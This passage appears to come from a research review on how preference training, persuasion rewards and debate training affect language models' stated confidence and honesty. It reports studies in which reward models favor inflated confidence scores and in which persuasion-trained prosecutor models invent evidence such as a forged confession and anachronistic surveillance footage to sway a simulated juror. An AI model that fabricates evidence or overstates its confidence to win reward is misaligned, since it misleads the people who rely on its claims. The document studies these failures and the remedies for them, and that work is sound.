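Leng and colleagues compared published versions of two models from before and after preference training. Llama-3-8B was trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and Tulu-2-7B with DPO. The earlier version of each model had already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 10.

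On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the SFT models gave a fairly broad range of confidence scores, while the models trained on preferences mostly gave scores near the top of the range. Leng and colleagues found the same shift on five other datasets, covering arithmetic, science, counting objects, common misconceptions and professional knowledge.

Higher scores are a calibration problem only if accuracy doesn't rise with them. To check this, Leng and colleagues ran PPO on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and measured ECE and accuracy. These are the results for Llama-3-8B when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning:

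| Dataset | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, PPO | ECE, SFT | ECE, PPO | Estimated confidence, SFT | Estimated confidence, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 12.2% | 11.0% | 0.861 | 0.884 | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| SciQ | 87.3% | 91.1% | 0.093 | 0.068 | 96.6% | 97.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.8% | 76.4% | 0.208 | 0.173 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 41.1% | 46.5% | 0.461 | 0.425 | 87.3% | 89.0% |
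| Object counting | 48.3% | 49.1% | 0.505 | 0.508 | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Professional knowledge | 48.0% | 50.5% | 0.431 | 0.408 | 91.1% | 91.2% |

The two columns on the right are not in the original work. If a model is overconfident in every group of answers, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. If it is underconfident in some groups, this sum is a little higher than its average confidence.

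In Leng and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B, calibration was mostly better after PPO than after SFT, although they say PPO made it worse. ECE fell on four of the six datasets in their table, and on five of the six when the model wrote out its reasoning first. Estimated confidence rose in all 12 cases, by at most 2.3 points, but accuracy usually rose by more. On GSM8K with written reasoning, for example, estimated confidence rose from 98.5% to 99.6% while accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%, so ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257.

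Much of the overconfidence was there before preference training. On GSM8K without reasoning, the SFT model solved 12% of the problems but was about 98% confident. Preference training could hardly raise that confidence further, which limits what we can learn from the experiment.

The results for the other models vary. When Mistral-7B answered without reasoning, PPO raised ECE on five of the six datasets, but by less than 0.02 each time. Leng and colleagues also compared SFT and DPO versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and ECE was lower after DPO in 16 of 24 comparisons. These figures don't support a general claim that preference training increases the calibration error of stated confidence.

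PPO also had no consistent effect on how well the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones. For Llama-3-8B, AUROC fell on five of the six datasets without reasoning and rose on five of the six with reasoning. Before and after training, it was always between 0.49 and 0.68, so the scores were a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

### What the reward model adds

In ordinary PPO, as Leng and colleagues ran it, none of the training prompts asked for a confidence score. The reward model therefore had little opportunity to reward one, and any rise in the scores was probably a side effect of training on other text. The researchers' test of identical replies with high and low scores was part of a set of four comparisons, which they built from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse reply. They ran all four on a dedicated reward model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B,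 and on Tulu-2-DPO-7B. (A DPO model can serve as a reward model because it implicitly scores a reply by how much more probable the reply has become since the reference model.)

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Better reply against worse reply, no scores | Both models usually preferred the better reply |
| Better reply with a score of 0 to 3, worse reply with 7 to 10 | Both models chose the worse reply much more often |
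| Better reply with a high score, same reply with a low score | Both models favored the high score |
| Worse reply with a high score, same reply with a low score | Both models favored the high score |

The last comparison is the most damaging to calibration because the reward models penalized low confidence scores on bad replies, where low confidence is appropriate. Leng and colleagues then tested more reward models and found the same bias in all of them, although its strength varied. The bias weakened but did not disappear when they removed the instructions that explained the confidence scale.

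Leng and colleagues also trained a model with a version of PPO in which a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score, and the ordinary reward model judged the reply with the score attached. They included this version as a baseline for their corrected training methods, but it also tests fairly directly what happens when a model can earn reward by stating a higher confidence score.

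Llama-3-8B learned to state very high confidence almost everywhere. When it answered without reasoning, its estimated average confidence was about 99% or more on all six datasets, while its accuracy ranged from 10% to 90%. On TruthfulQA, ECE was 0.548, compared with 0.461 before PPO and 0.425 after ordinary PPO. Across the 12 tests with and without written reasoning, ECE ended up above its SFT level in nine. AUROC without reasoning was between 0.50 and 0.52, so its confidence scores had become almost useless for finding mistakes.

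The reward model's preference for high scores seems to have caused at least part of the damage. When Leng and colleagues kept the added prompts but replaced the reward model with one they had trained to prefer low scores on worse replies, ECE was lower on every dataset without reasoning.

The effect was weaker in Mistral-7B. Its ECE without reasoning rose above the SFT level on five datasets, but by no more than 0.044. Leng and colleagues trained this model with a drift penalty that started five times as high as for Llama-3-8B, and with a learning rate one fifth as large. Both differences would limit how far the model could move toward scores that earned higher rewards. The two models were also trained with different reward models, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the penalty.

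It is less clear why reward models favor high confidence scores. They might have generalized from raters who liked assertive answers. They might also treat a low score as evidence that the reply is poor, which would fit the instructions to rate confidence in the reply's "accuracy or helpfulness." That inference would be reasonable for replies the reward model can't check, but it fails to discount the score when the language model has an incentive to inflate it.

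There is better evidence that hedged wording makes people less likely to rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on plain statements 86% of the time, on emphatic ones 89% of the time, and on hedged ones 9.5% of the time. The reward model gave hedged statements an average score of −1.86, far below both other kinds. Ignoring a hedged answer can be sensible, so these figures don't show that people are biased. The correlation that Hosking and colleagues found between ratings of assertiveness and quality doesn't show bias either, because it can't establish that assertive wording caused the higher quality ratings. The reliance figures do show that a developer who rewarded answers for being relied on would strongly discourage hedging, unless the reward also depended on whether relying on the answer was right.

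*Relying on the Unreliable* reports that models still favored emphatic phrases over hedges even at the highest temperature available. A developer who used temperature to correct token probabilities, as Kadavath and colleagues did, could therefore get reasonable probabilities from a model whose text still sounds too sure.

### Overconfidence with nobody to persuade

If models become overconfident only because they are trained to please raters, training with verifiable rewards should not make them overconfident. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested this at Amazon in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to output the correct choice directly. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, let the model write out its reasoning first and rewarded it only for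 a correct final choice.

Confidence here is the token probability of the final choice, such as the letter C. On CommonsenseQA, the results were:

| Model size | Accuracy at start | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, GRPO | ECE at start | ECE, SFT | ECE, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 67.5% | 68.6% | 73.7% | 0.299 | 0.074 | 0.244 |
| 4 billion | 77.0% | 79.1% | 81.8% | 0.210 | 0.088 | 0.170 |
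| 8 billion | 80.5% | 81.3% | 83.8% | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.148 |

GRPO produced the most accurate models, but they were extremely overconfident, giving most of their choices a probability close to 1. The same contrast with supervised fine-tuning appeared on another set of everyday-knowledge questions and on two sets of prompts that the model had to classify as safe or unsafe. Supervised fine-tuning gave the lower expected calibration error (ECE) in every case, including on datasets that neither method had used for training.

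The models were already overconfident before GRPO trained them with a right-or-wrong reward, so this reward may not cause overconfidence as a preference reward does. GRPO lowered ECE in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute this mainly to the gain in accuracy, since the distribution of confidence hardly changed. Adding ECE to accuracy again gives an estimate of average confidence, which rose from 97.3% to 98.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model on CommonsenseQA. GRPO did not correct the existing overconfidence and may have made it very slightly worse.

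To find out why, the researchers sampled 64 answers to each question from the starting models. Depending on the model and dataset, between 94.6% and 99.9% of the answers gave the final choice a probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning makes some of a model's own outputs more likely, so there were almost no moderately confident answers to reinforce. This reward would not have favored them anyway, because a correct choice earns the same reward whatever its probability.

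Yaldiz and colleagues think the final token mostly copies a decision the model already made in its reasoning. Suppose a model considers both B and C, then ends its reasoning with "so the answer is C". The next letter will almost certainly be C, even if the model would have chosen B half the time. The probability of that letter measures how likely the model is to write it after that reasoning, and is little guide to whether the reasoning is sound. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) noticed the same problem when they compared token probabilities with stated confidence, and they made stated confidence their main measure.

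This makes the comparison with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) harder to interpret. The SFT models answered without reasoning, so the probability of their final token still reflected the choice between the options. The two methods differed in their training objective and in whether the model reasoned before answering, and either difference could account for much of the gap in ECE.

The Amazon experiment therefore shows that overconfidence can exist and persist without preference rewards, but it doesn't rule out that such rewards add to it. The two sets of results are compatible. Leng and colleagues changed how the reward model treated stated confidence and found that Llama-3-8B's confidence changed with it, while Yaldiz and colleagues never measured stated confidence. A more decisive experiment would train one copy of a model on preferences and another on an answer key, let both reason, and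 ask both for a confidence score before and after training.

### Newer models and harder questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 widely used models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They preregistered the study, committing to their planned analyses in advance. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of their answers were right.

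The gap between confidence and accuracy depended heavily on difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6%, and when judging whether a given answer was a fabrication. On science questions and reading passages, nearly all of them were underconfident. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that when questions get harder, confidence drops less than accuracy does.

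Ordinary question sets make this hard to study, because a harder set usually also covers different material. Michael and colleagues therefore built a test called LifeEval. They give a model a person's sex and current age, and the model predicts the age at death and gives a probability that its prediction is within a certain number of years of the truth. They can then calculate the real probability from United States life tables, and they can make the task harder by narrowing the range without changing anything else about the question.

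The models were overconfident on the hardest version of the task and underconfident on the easiest. When the guess had to be within one year, their average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%. When it could be off by up to 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

Models marketed as reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six chat models. Their average ECE on LifeEval was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models. The reasoning models' stated confidence averaged 53.5%, and their guesses had a 54.2% chance of being within range. The chat models' stated confidence averaged 66.5%, but their guesses had only a 52.8% chance. The correlation between stated confidence and the real probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

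Step-by-step reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because Michael and colleagues told the chat models to reason step by step too. Tian and colleagues had also found that such a prompt didn't improve stated confidence. The reasoning models differ from the chat models in other ways, including size and training, and Michael and colleagues didn't design their study to separate these causes. They suggest that RLHF may increase stated overconfidence if users prefer confident answers, but they tested only finished models, none of them released in 2026.

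The hard-easy effect also complicates every before-and-after comparison on a fixed set of questions. If training improves a model's accuracy, the questions become easier for it, and its overconfidence will tend to shrink even if the model gets no better at judging its own answers. This probably happened in the experiments by Leng and colleagues and by Yaldiz and colleagues, where accuracy improved and confidence barely changed. LifeEval would give a fairer comparison, because life tables limit how much better any guess can get. If a model gave the same guesses and ranges after preference training but stated higher probabilities, greater accuracy couldn't justify the increase.

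## Experiments that reward a model for changing minds

Preference training rewards replies that a rater likes. Some researchers instead reward a model for how far it moves a listener's belief, with no opponent arguing back. The best evidence shows that a model trained this way makes many more false claims and, less clearly, that it gets worse at recognizing them.

Falsehood and overconfidence are different faults, though one can come with the other. If a model invents a witness but internally assigns a low probability to that person's existence, it is lying, but its internal confidence may be well calibrated. If it assigns a high probability, it is overconfident too. An unchanged tone can also become more misleading when accuracy falls. Suppose a model states every claim flatly before and after training, while the share of true claims falls from 90% to 75%. A reader who takes flat wording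 at face value will now be wrong about a quarter of the claims instead of a tenth.

### Prosecutors at the Old Bailey

The courtroom experiments of Wei and colleagues use records of criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's Central Criminal Court. Each of the 1,221 cases has a description of the charge and a numbered list of evidence. The researchers used 1,121 cases for training and the other 100 for testing. The model playing the prosecutor sees the evidence list, but the juror does not. In each of the three rounds, the prosecutor reasons privately before writing its argument, and the juror gives its probability, a verdict, and reasons.

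The prosecutors were two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror and was not trained. A neutral juror started with a 0.5 probability of guilt. A stubborn one started at 0.1 and was told to discount vague or rhetorical arguments and to require specific, corroborated proof. Training lasted 100 steps and rewarded the prosecutor for how much it raised the juror's probability of guilt. The prompt also asked the prosecutor to be honest, but the reward did not depend on honesty.

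The stubborn juror demanded a lot of evidence but couldn't check whether it was real. Its instructions said that the prosecutor might hold evidence back, but that "the evidence they do reveal is always true." It also heard no defense. In the exposure model, the chance that someone exposes an invented exhibit is therefore close to zero. Vague arguments earned little reward, so when the real record was thin, the prosecutor could earn the most by inventing specific evidence.

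Both models learned to do this. The stubborn juror's probability could rise by at most 0.9. Qwen3-4B raised it by 0.49 on average before training and by 0.86 afterwards. Qwen3-8B went from 0.37 to the same level. Against this juror, the models fabricated about one claim per game before training and more than six afterwards, when nearly every game contained at least one. Training against the neutral juror had a weaker effect, with fabrications in 73% of games.

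One case concerned two men accused of stealing a sailor's clothes, which a constable had found under a bed. After the first round, the stubborn juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and pointed out that there was no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. In the second round, the trained Qwen3-4B invented evidence to answer this objection. It described a handwritten note in which one of the accused admitted everything, and footage from a surveillance video, although the trial took place no later than 1913.

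The evidence lists were the same before and after training, so the juror's extra belief can only have come from better selection, stronger presentation or invention. The theory of Bayesian persuasion implies that a rational juror who understood the prosecutor's strategy would not become more convinced on average. This juror did, so the training made it more confident without giving it any more real evidence. That is also a form of overconfidence, but in the juror rather than in the model that Wei and colleagues trained.

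After the courtroom training, both models also fabricated substantially more on two tasks they had not trained on, and Qwen3-8B more than doubled its number of fabrications. In one task, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, and the facts are five features such as a garage or a quiet street. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy, using five claims that are known to be true or false.

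These counts come from an auditing model, the same Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that played the juror. Doctoral students reviewed its verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81). The check didn't cover models trained on persuasion alone, because the 30 games came from untrained models and models trained with a penalty for misconduct. The students were also judging verdicts the auditor had already given, which may have increased agreement. Still, only a very large error in the audit could account for a rise from one fabrication to six.

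### Confidence in the prosecutor's arguments

Wei and colleagues did not audit overconfidence as a separate category. They sorted the prosecutor's tactics into 42 strategies, 11 of which they call misaligned, and confidence comes into several of them:

| What the prosecutor does | How the audit treats it |
|---|---|
| Invents a checkable fact, such as a witness or document | False information |
| Presents a hedged or speculative piece of evidence as a definite finding | Misrepresentation |
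| Tells the juror what probability of guilt to hold | Belief coercion |
| Calls the evidence overwhelming without misstating any of it | Neither false information nor misrepresentation |

The first three categories grew the most during training. Growth in misrepresentation and belief coercion suggests, but doesn't establish, that the prosecutors' language became more certain. Misrepresentation also covers changing who said something or when, and the audit has no separate count for emphatic language.

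The probabilities in the arguments are also hard to interpret as measures of the model's confidence. In the case of the sailor's clothes, the model's private reasoning included an estimate that the chance of guilt was "likely above 80%" after its new evidence, but its argument to the juror gave the chance as over 90%. In another case, Qwen3-8B's argument gave the chance of guilt as at least 98%. The model generated these numbers to persuade the juror, so they need not match what it would report if asked directly. One pair of private and public figures can't show a general pattern, but comparing such pairs across all games would be a simple way to measure how much the model overstated its confidence to the juror.

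Wei and colleagues collected 8,800 games from untrained and differently prompted versions of the two models to find out which strategies worked. Some cases are easier to win than others, and some prompts produce better arguments, so they first removed the average effect of each case and of each combination of model and prompt. They then measured how strongly each strategy was associated with the juror's final belief. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies with the strongest positive associations.

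Some legitimate strategies, including logical argument, also had clear positive associations. The reward did not specifically favor dishonesty, but it gave the model no reason to prefer a sound argument to an invented confession that worked equally well. These correlations can't show how much any one tactic contributed, partly because a forceful argument may use several at once.

### Whether the model recognizes what it made up

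After training, a prosecutor that fabricates six claims per game might be able to recognize them as false, or it might have lost the ability to tell what the record contains. To separate these explanations, Wei and colleagues saved each model at steps 0, 50 and 100 and took 100 fabricated claims from each version. They then showed every set of claims, with the real evidence, to every version of the same model and asked whether each claim was true.

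Testing each version only on its own fabrications would have mixed changes in the model's judgment with changes in the fabrications, which work against each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the untrained model accepts 30% of early fabrications and 15% of late ones, while the trained model accepts 40% and 25%. If each judged only its own claims, the error rate would appear to fall from 30% to 25%, although the trained model is worse on both sets. Testing both versions on the same claims avoids this mistake.

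The results followed this pattern. Later fabrications were more blatant, and any given version of the model caught them more easily. But when tested on the same claims, later versions accepted more fabrications as true. This is the closest available evidence that rewarding persuasion damages a model's ability to tell supported claims from unsupported ones, not just its willingness to be honest.

Error rates were higher when the judge interrupted the argument to ask the question, which the prosecutor had to answer truthfully, than when the researchers asked it outside an argument.

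Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to hallucination under pressure. The model could also still be lying, because a model that has learned to win in this role might say "true" to help its case. That explanation is less plausible for the direct question. The long conversation may also distract a small model from the evidence list.

The models answered only true or false, without giving a probability, so there is no stated confidence to compare with accuracy and calibration error can't be measured. Every claim in the test was also fabricated, so the results can't show whether the models became worse at telling true from false or just more willing to say "true."

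Suppose a model accepts 80% of real evidence and 30% of fabrications. Its AUROC, which measures how well its answers separate the two, is 0.75. If training raises these rates to 90% and 40%, the model accepts more fabrications but its AUROC stays at 0.75. If training raises only the rate for fabrications, to 40%, AUROC falls to 0.70. Adding real evidence to the test would distinguish these cases, and asking the model for probabilities would let the test measure calibration too.

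A smaller problem with the test is that some of its claims are ambiguous. One example claim is that nobody reported seeing a phantom on the night of a killing. The test counts this claim as fabricated, but a model could reasonably call it true if the record mentions no sighting. Such claims raise the error rate, but they affect every version of the model equally, so they don't explain why later versions did worse.

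A bigger limitation is that Wei and colleagues did not also train the model for 100 steps with a reward unrelated to persuasion, such as one for identifying which claims the evidence supports. The later versions had 100 more steps of reinforcement learning than the first, so some of the decline might come from reinforcement learning in general. Such a comparison could follow the approach of Kenton and colleagues, who used verifiable-reward training as a benchmark in mathematics.

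### Attempts to keep the prosecutor honest

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies against the stubborn juror. They began with a prompt that defined all 42 strategies and prohibited the 11 misaligned ones. In some runs, they also fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning on 614 clean games, written either by the model or by GPT-5.4-mini. In other runs, they added a penalty to the reward, and in a separate set they trained the model to detect fabrications.

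The table gives the change in the number of misaligned strategies per game. The first three rows show the effect before reinforcement learning, and the next two show it after 200 steps with the penalty. The last row compares models trained for persuasion with and without detection training.

| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy guidance | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Guidance and the model's own clean games | −19.2% | −27.2% |
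| Guidance and clean games from GPT-5.4-mini | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| Guidance and penalty | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini games and penalty | −72.1% | −60.5% |
| Detection training | Almost none | Almost none |

Once the model was rewarded for persuasion alone, it quickly returned to the prohibited tactics, despite the guidance and the examples without them. The versions that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini used these tactics somewhat less than the others.

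In one game, Qwen3-4B planned in its private reasoning to make no false claims, but the same plan included a letter that was not in the evidence. It then told the jury the letter's date and said that someone had checked it against the original estate records. Wei and colleagues take this as a further sign that the model sometimes fails to notice that it is fabricating. But a written promise to be honest is weak evidence of whether a model can recognize its own fabrications.

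The penalty took 0.3 off the prosecutor's reward for each of the 11 misaligned strategies that the auditor found in a game. Since the juror's belief could rise by at most 0.9, using three strategies canceled the largest possible gain. The penalty greatly reduced the use of these strategies, and the reduction lasted, but it also limited what the model learned about persuasion. With guidance and the penalty, the rise in the juror's belief grew by 27.3% for Qwen3-4B and 26.0% for Qwen3-8B. Without either, it had grown by about 76% and 132% after 100 steps.

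Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, such as dictating the juror's belief, while distortion of the facts was harder to remove. This may be partly because the penalty depends only on whether a strategy appears in a game. The first fabricated claim adds 0.3 to the penalty, and further ones add nothing. Penalizing each fabricated claim might work better, but Wei and colleagues did not test this.

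The penalty for belief coercion also gives the model a reason to avoid stating probabilities, but not to make them more accurate. A prosecutor who tells the juror that guilt is 90% likely risks the penalty even if 90% is a reasonable estimate.

The penalty also does little to curb expressions of certainty that don't misstate the evidence. In the case of the sailor's clothes, a model trained with the penalty argued from the real record without inventing a confession, which was a clear improvement in truthfulness. But its argument remained as one-sided as the role required. It called the defendants' explanations "highly incriminating" and presented a guilty verdict as the most honest reading of the evidence. The juror's probability rose from 0.35 after the first round to 0.82 after the second.

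Wei and colleagues used detection training to address the decline found in the earlier test. While the model trained for persuasion, it also learned to label claims as true or false in the middle of a game. Fabricated claims were about 10 words long and real evidence about 33, so the model could have learned to judge by length. To prevent this, they added false claims made by changing one detail in real evidence, and true claims made by paraphrasing it.

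Detection became almost perfect, but the prosecutor used nearly as many misaligned strategies as before. The penalty reduced misconduct but did not significantly improve detection. If a model can identify nearly all fabrications when asked but keeps producing them, most of the remaining ones count as deception under the researchers' definition.

Training can restore the model's ability to recognize unsupported claims, at least when asked, which could make its stated confidence more useful. But the model may not use that ability while arguing, because it is still rewarded for convincing the juror.

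The comparison between remedies gave similar results with Qwen3-14B, and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the juror. But the prosecutors were all fairly small models and the jurors were simulated, and Wei and colleagues caution that real people may respond differently.

### Persuasion on contested claims

Rewarding persuasion doesn't have to produce such extreme results. In Cheng and You's experiments, a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, argued for claims from collections of human debates. The listener, Llama-3.1-8B, rated its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support." The reward was how far the listener moved toward supporting the claim. Training used about 2,700 examples and two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The table shows the average gain on the seven-point scale after three rounds of argument.

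| Listener | Before training | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The trained model became more persuasive even with the two listeners that weren't used in training, so it had learned more than one listener's quirks. But persuasion depended far more on the listener than on the training. The untrained model moved Mistral-7B more than six times as far as it moved Llama-3.1-8B. Winning over one listener may therefore be a poor guide to how strong an argument is.

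Cheng and You write that their models learned to persuade by including more information and "providing more calibration." This seems to contradict the courtroom results, but they support it with examples rather than a calibration score. Many of the claims being argued are also matters of opinion, so there is no answer key for checking the model's confidence. Some listeners plausibly respond well to hedged arguments, in which case a reward for persuasion would favor hedging. But the model would then learn to hedge as much as the listener likes, which may differ from how much the evidence justifies.

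The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why Wei and colleagues' courtroom models behaved worse. Looser restraint on training probably wasn't the reason, because Cheng and You used a smaller drift penalty (0.001, against 0.01 in the courtroom experiment) and rewards that could be several times larger, which weakens the penalty further. The prosecutors had an easier way to win, because the juror had instructions to treat whatever they presented as true. Cheng and You also did not check their models' arguments for invented facts, so they could have missed some.

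Language models are often poor judges of misleading arguments. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o answered 55.9% of a set of difficult multiple-choice questions correctly. After three turns of arguments for a wrong answer, it had abandoned 51% of its correct answers, and its accuracy had fallen to 27.3%. When the arguments favored the right answer, it abandoned 85% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy rose to 93.5%. Arguments for the right answer changed its mind more often, but a persuader assigned a wrong answer would still have won about half the time.

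Researchers are also finding more efficient ways to train on a listener's belief. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a method that measures the listener's belief during the conversation and rewards the persuader for progress as it happens. Persuaders trained this way substantially outperformed those rewarded only for the outcome, and learned to diagnose what the listener thought before acting on it. The earlier feedback could also teach a persuader sooner which unsupported claims persuade, unless something else in the reward discourages making them.

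### Persuading people about politics

The listeners in these training experiments were language models, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In total, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom took part in three experiments, in which 19 models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a percentage scale before and after the conversation. The researchers also used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims the models made.

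They tried two ways of making models more persuasive. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. With Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B, this added only 0.26 percentage points of opinion change, which could easily be due to chance.

The second method used a reward model, trained on 56,283 further conversations to predict how much each reply would change a participant's mind. At every turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points for the same two models. For the smaller one, it raised the total effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or exceeded the effect of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain was smaller, at 0.63 points on average, for models that commercial developers had already trained extensively.

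More persuasive models made more claims that looked like evidence. The reward model's choices added an average of 1.15 checkable claims to each of the Llama models' conversations. A prompt that told models to supply facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy tested, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. It moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a prompt that only told models to be as persuasive as possible. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts.

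Where these methods increased persuasion, they also systematically reduced factual accuracy. One plausible reason is that a model runs out of well-supported facts when it has to produce many for one side. A listener can't check 25 claims in a conversation that lasts nine minutes on average, so the less reliable ones may persuade just as well. Something similar happened in the courtroom experiment, although the listeners here were real people and nobody told them to trust the evidence.

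The result is weaker evidence of how training affects a model's own confidence. Selecting the most persuasive of 12 replies doesn't change the model, so it can't damage the model's calibration or its ability to recognize false claims. The result shows which of a model's existing replies a persuasion reward would favor, and reinforcement learning with the same reward would make those replies more common. Supervised fine-tuning changed the model but did not make it significantly more persuasive.

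Hackenburg and colleagues assessed whether claims were accurate, not how certain the model was of them. If the models stated the additional false claims as flatly as the true ones, their tone became more misleading even if their wording was no more emphatic. But if they hedged the doubtful claims, the loss of accuracy would overstate the problem. To distinguish these cases, fact-checkers would have to rate how certain each claim sounds as well as whether it is true, and researchers would have to ask the model for a probability outside the conversation. Neither the courtroom study nor Cheng and You's experiments compared the persuader's own probabilities with how often its claims were true, so the effect of persuasion training on stated confidence remains largely unmeasured.

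## Experiments that train models to beat an opponent

In the persuasion experiments, nobody argued against the model. Debate training adds an opponent, which seems to improve accuracy. In one experiment the judge reached better verdicts as the debaters improved, and in another the model gave better answers. But the critics in these experiments also learned to attack correct answers, often in emphatic language. None of the experiments measured whether the model that gave the answer was well calibrated.

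### Debaters who can't choose their side

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to clearly improve a judge's accuracy by training models to debate. Earlier training of Claude on single-turn debates had not made the judge significantly more accurate.

The debates were about multiple-choice questions on short stories. One copy of a model defended the correct answer and another defended the most tempting wrong one. Both could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Each copy wrote an opening argument without seeing the other's, then a second argument after reading both openings.

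The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, and a debater's reward was the probability the judge assigned to that debater's side being right. A probability of 80% gave a reward of 0.8. The standard version of GPT-4-Turbo was a poor choice because the probabilities it wrote out were overconfident. It also chose a lone advocate's answer 72% of the time, although that answer was right only half the time.

Arnesen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the judge on 851 debates and 760 single-advocate transcripts from earlier research, using the verdicts and confidence levels of human judges. They got the best calibration by measuring the judge's confidence from its token probabilities for the two debaters' names instead of the percentages it wrote. People and GPT-4-Turbo wrote the arguments in these transcripts, so the judge may not have stayed calibrated on the new debaters, whose style changed as they trained.

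The debaters were copies of Llama-3-8B. They first learned to imitate earlier debates, then practiced against themselves. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches and continued the debate from both. A version of DPO trained it toward the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. Unlike ordinary DPO, this version also took into account how much better that speech did. The researchers trained single advocates in the same way, but with no opponent.

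Training made both kinds of model more convincing. The debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%, and the single advocates' success rate with the judge rose from 36% to 50%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points in the debates but showed no clear trend with single advocates.

The judge's average accuracy over all stages of training depended on what it could read:

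| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One advocate, who had the right answer half the time | 68% |
| An advocate for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| An advocate for each answer, side by side, with no replies | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The judge benefited mostly from hearing both sides. Replies seemed to add little, since the judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could respond to the other. The theoretical case for debate relies on opponents exposing each other's overconfident claims, and these opponents apparently did little of that.

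Training against an opponent still seems to have changed what the models learned. By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the stories than at the start. The single advocates quoted 70% less, although the amount varied so much that the trend was barely significant. When Arnesen and colleagues replaced the judge with an untrained GPT-4o, the debaters' win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the single advocates. The single advocates had probably learned to exploit quirks of the judge they trained with.

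A model can quote more without making more careful claims. In one debate, two copies of the fully trained model argued about why a family was traveling through space. Both wrote that the story explicitly gave the motive, but one said it was missionary work and the other said it was money. The passages they quoted didn't state either motive outright. One debate isn't enough to tell whether training made such claims more common, but the format encourages them. A model that has to defend the wrong answer in half its debates, and always claims to be certain, will be overconfident by 50 percentage points on average.

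Those claims are advocacy, so they may differ from what the model would tell a user who asked the same question. Irving and colleagues wanted players to choose their own positions partly to avoid this problem.

### A solver who chooses the answer

Kenton and colleagues let a model in the role of Alice choose its own answer to each mathematics problem. A model in the role of Bob then critiqued the answer, and each received its share of the judge's votes as a reward.

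A model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played both roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The larger model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the training.

The researchers compared debate with single-advocate training and verifiable-reward training, both without Bob.

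| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Single advocate | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| Verifiable rewards | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the single advocate and verifiable rewards. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the single advocate's. They warn that this probability is too high because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent evidence.

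After the peak, the single advocate's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, but accuracy under debate leveled off. That stability is probably more useful than debate's two extra points at the peak, because a developer with no answer key would not know when to stop training.

To track judge exploitation, the researchers measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

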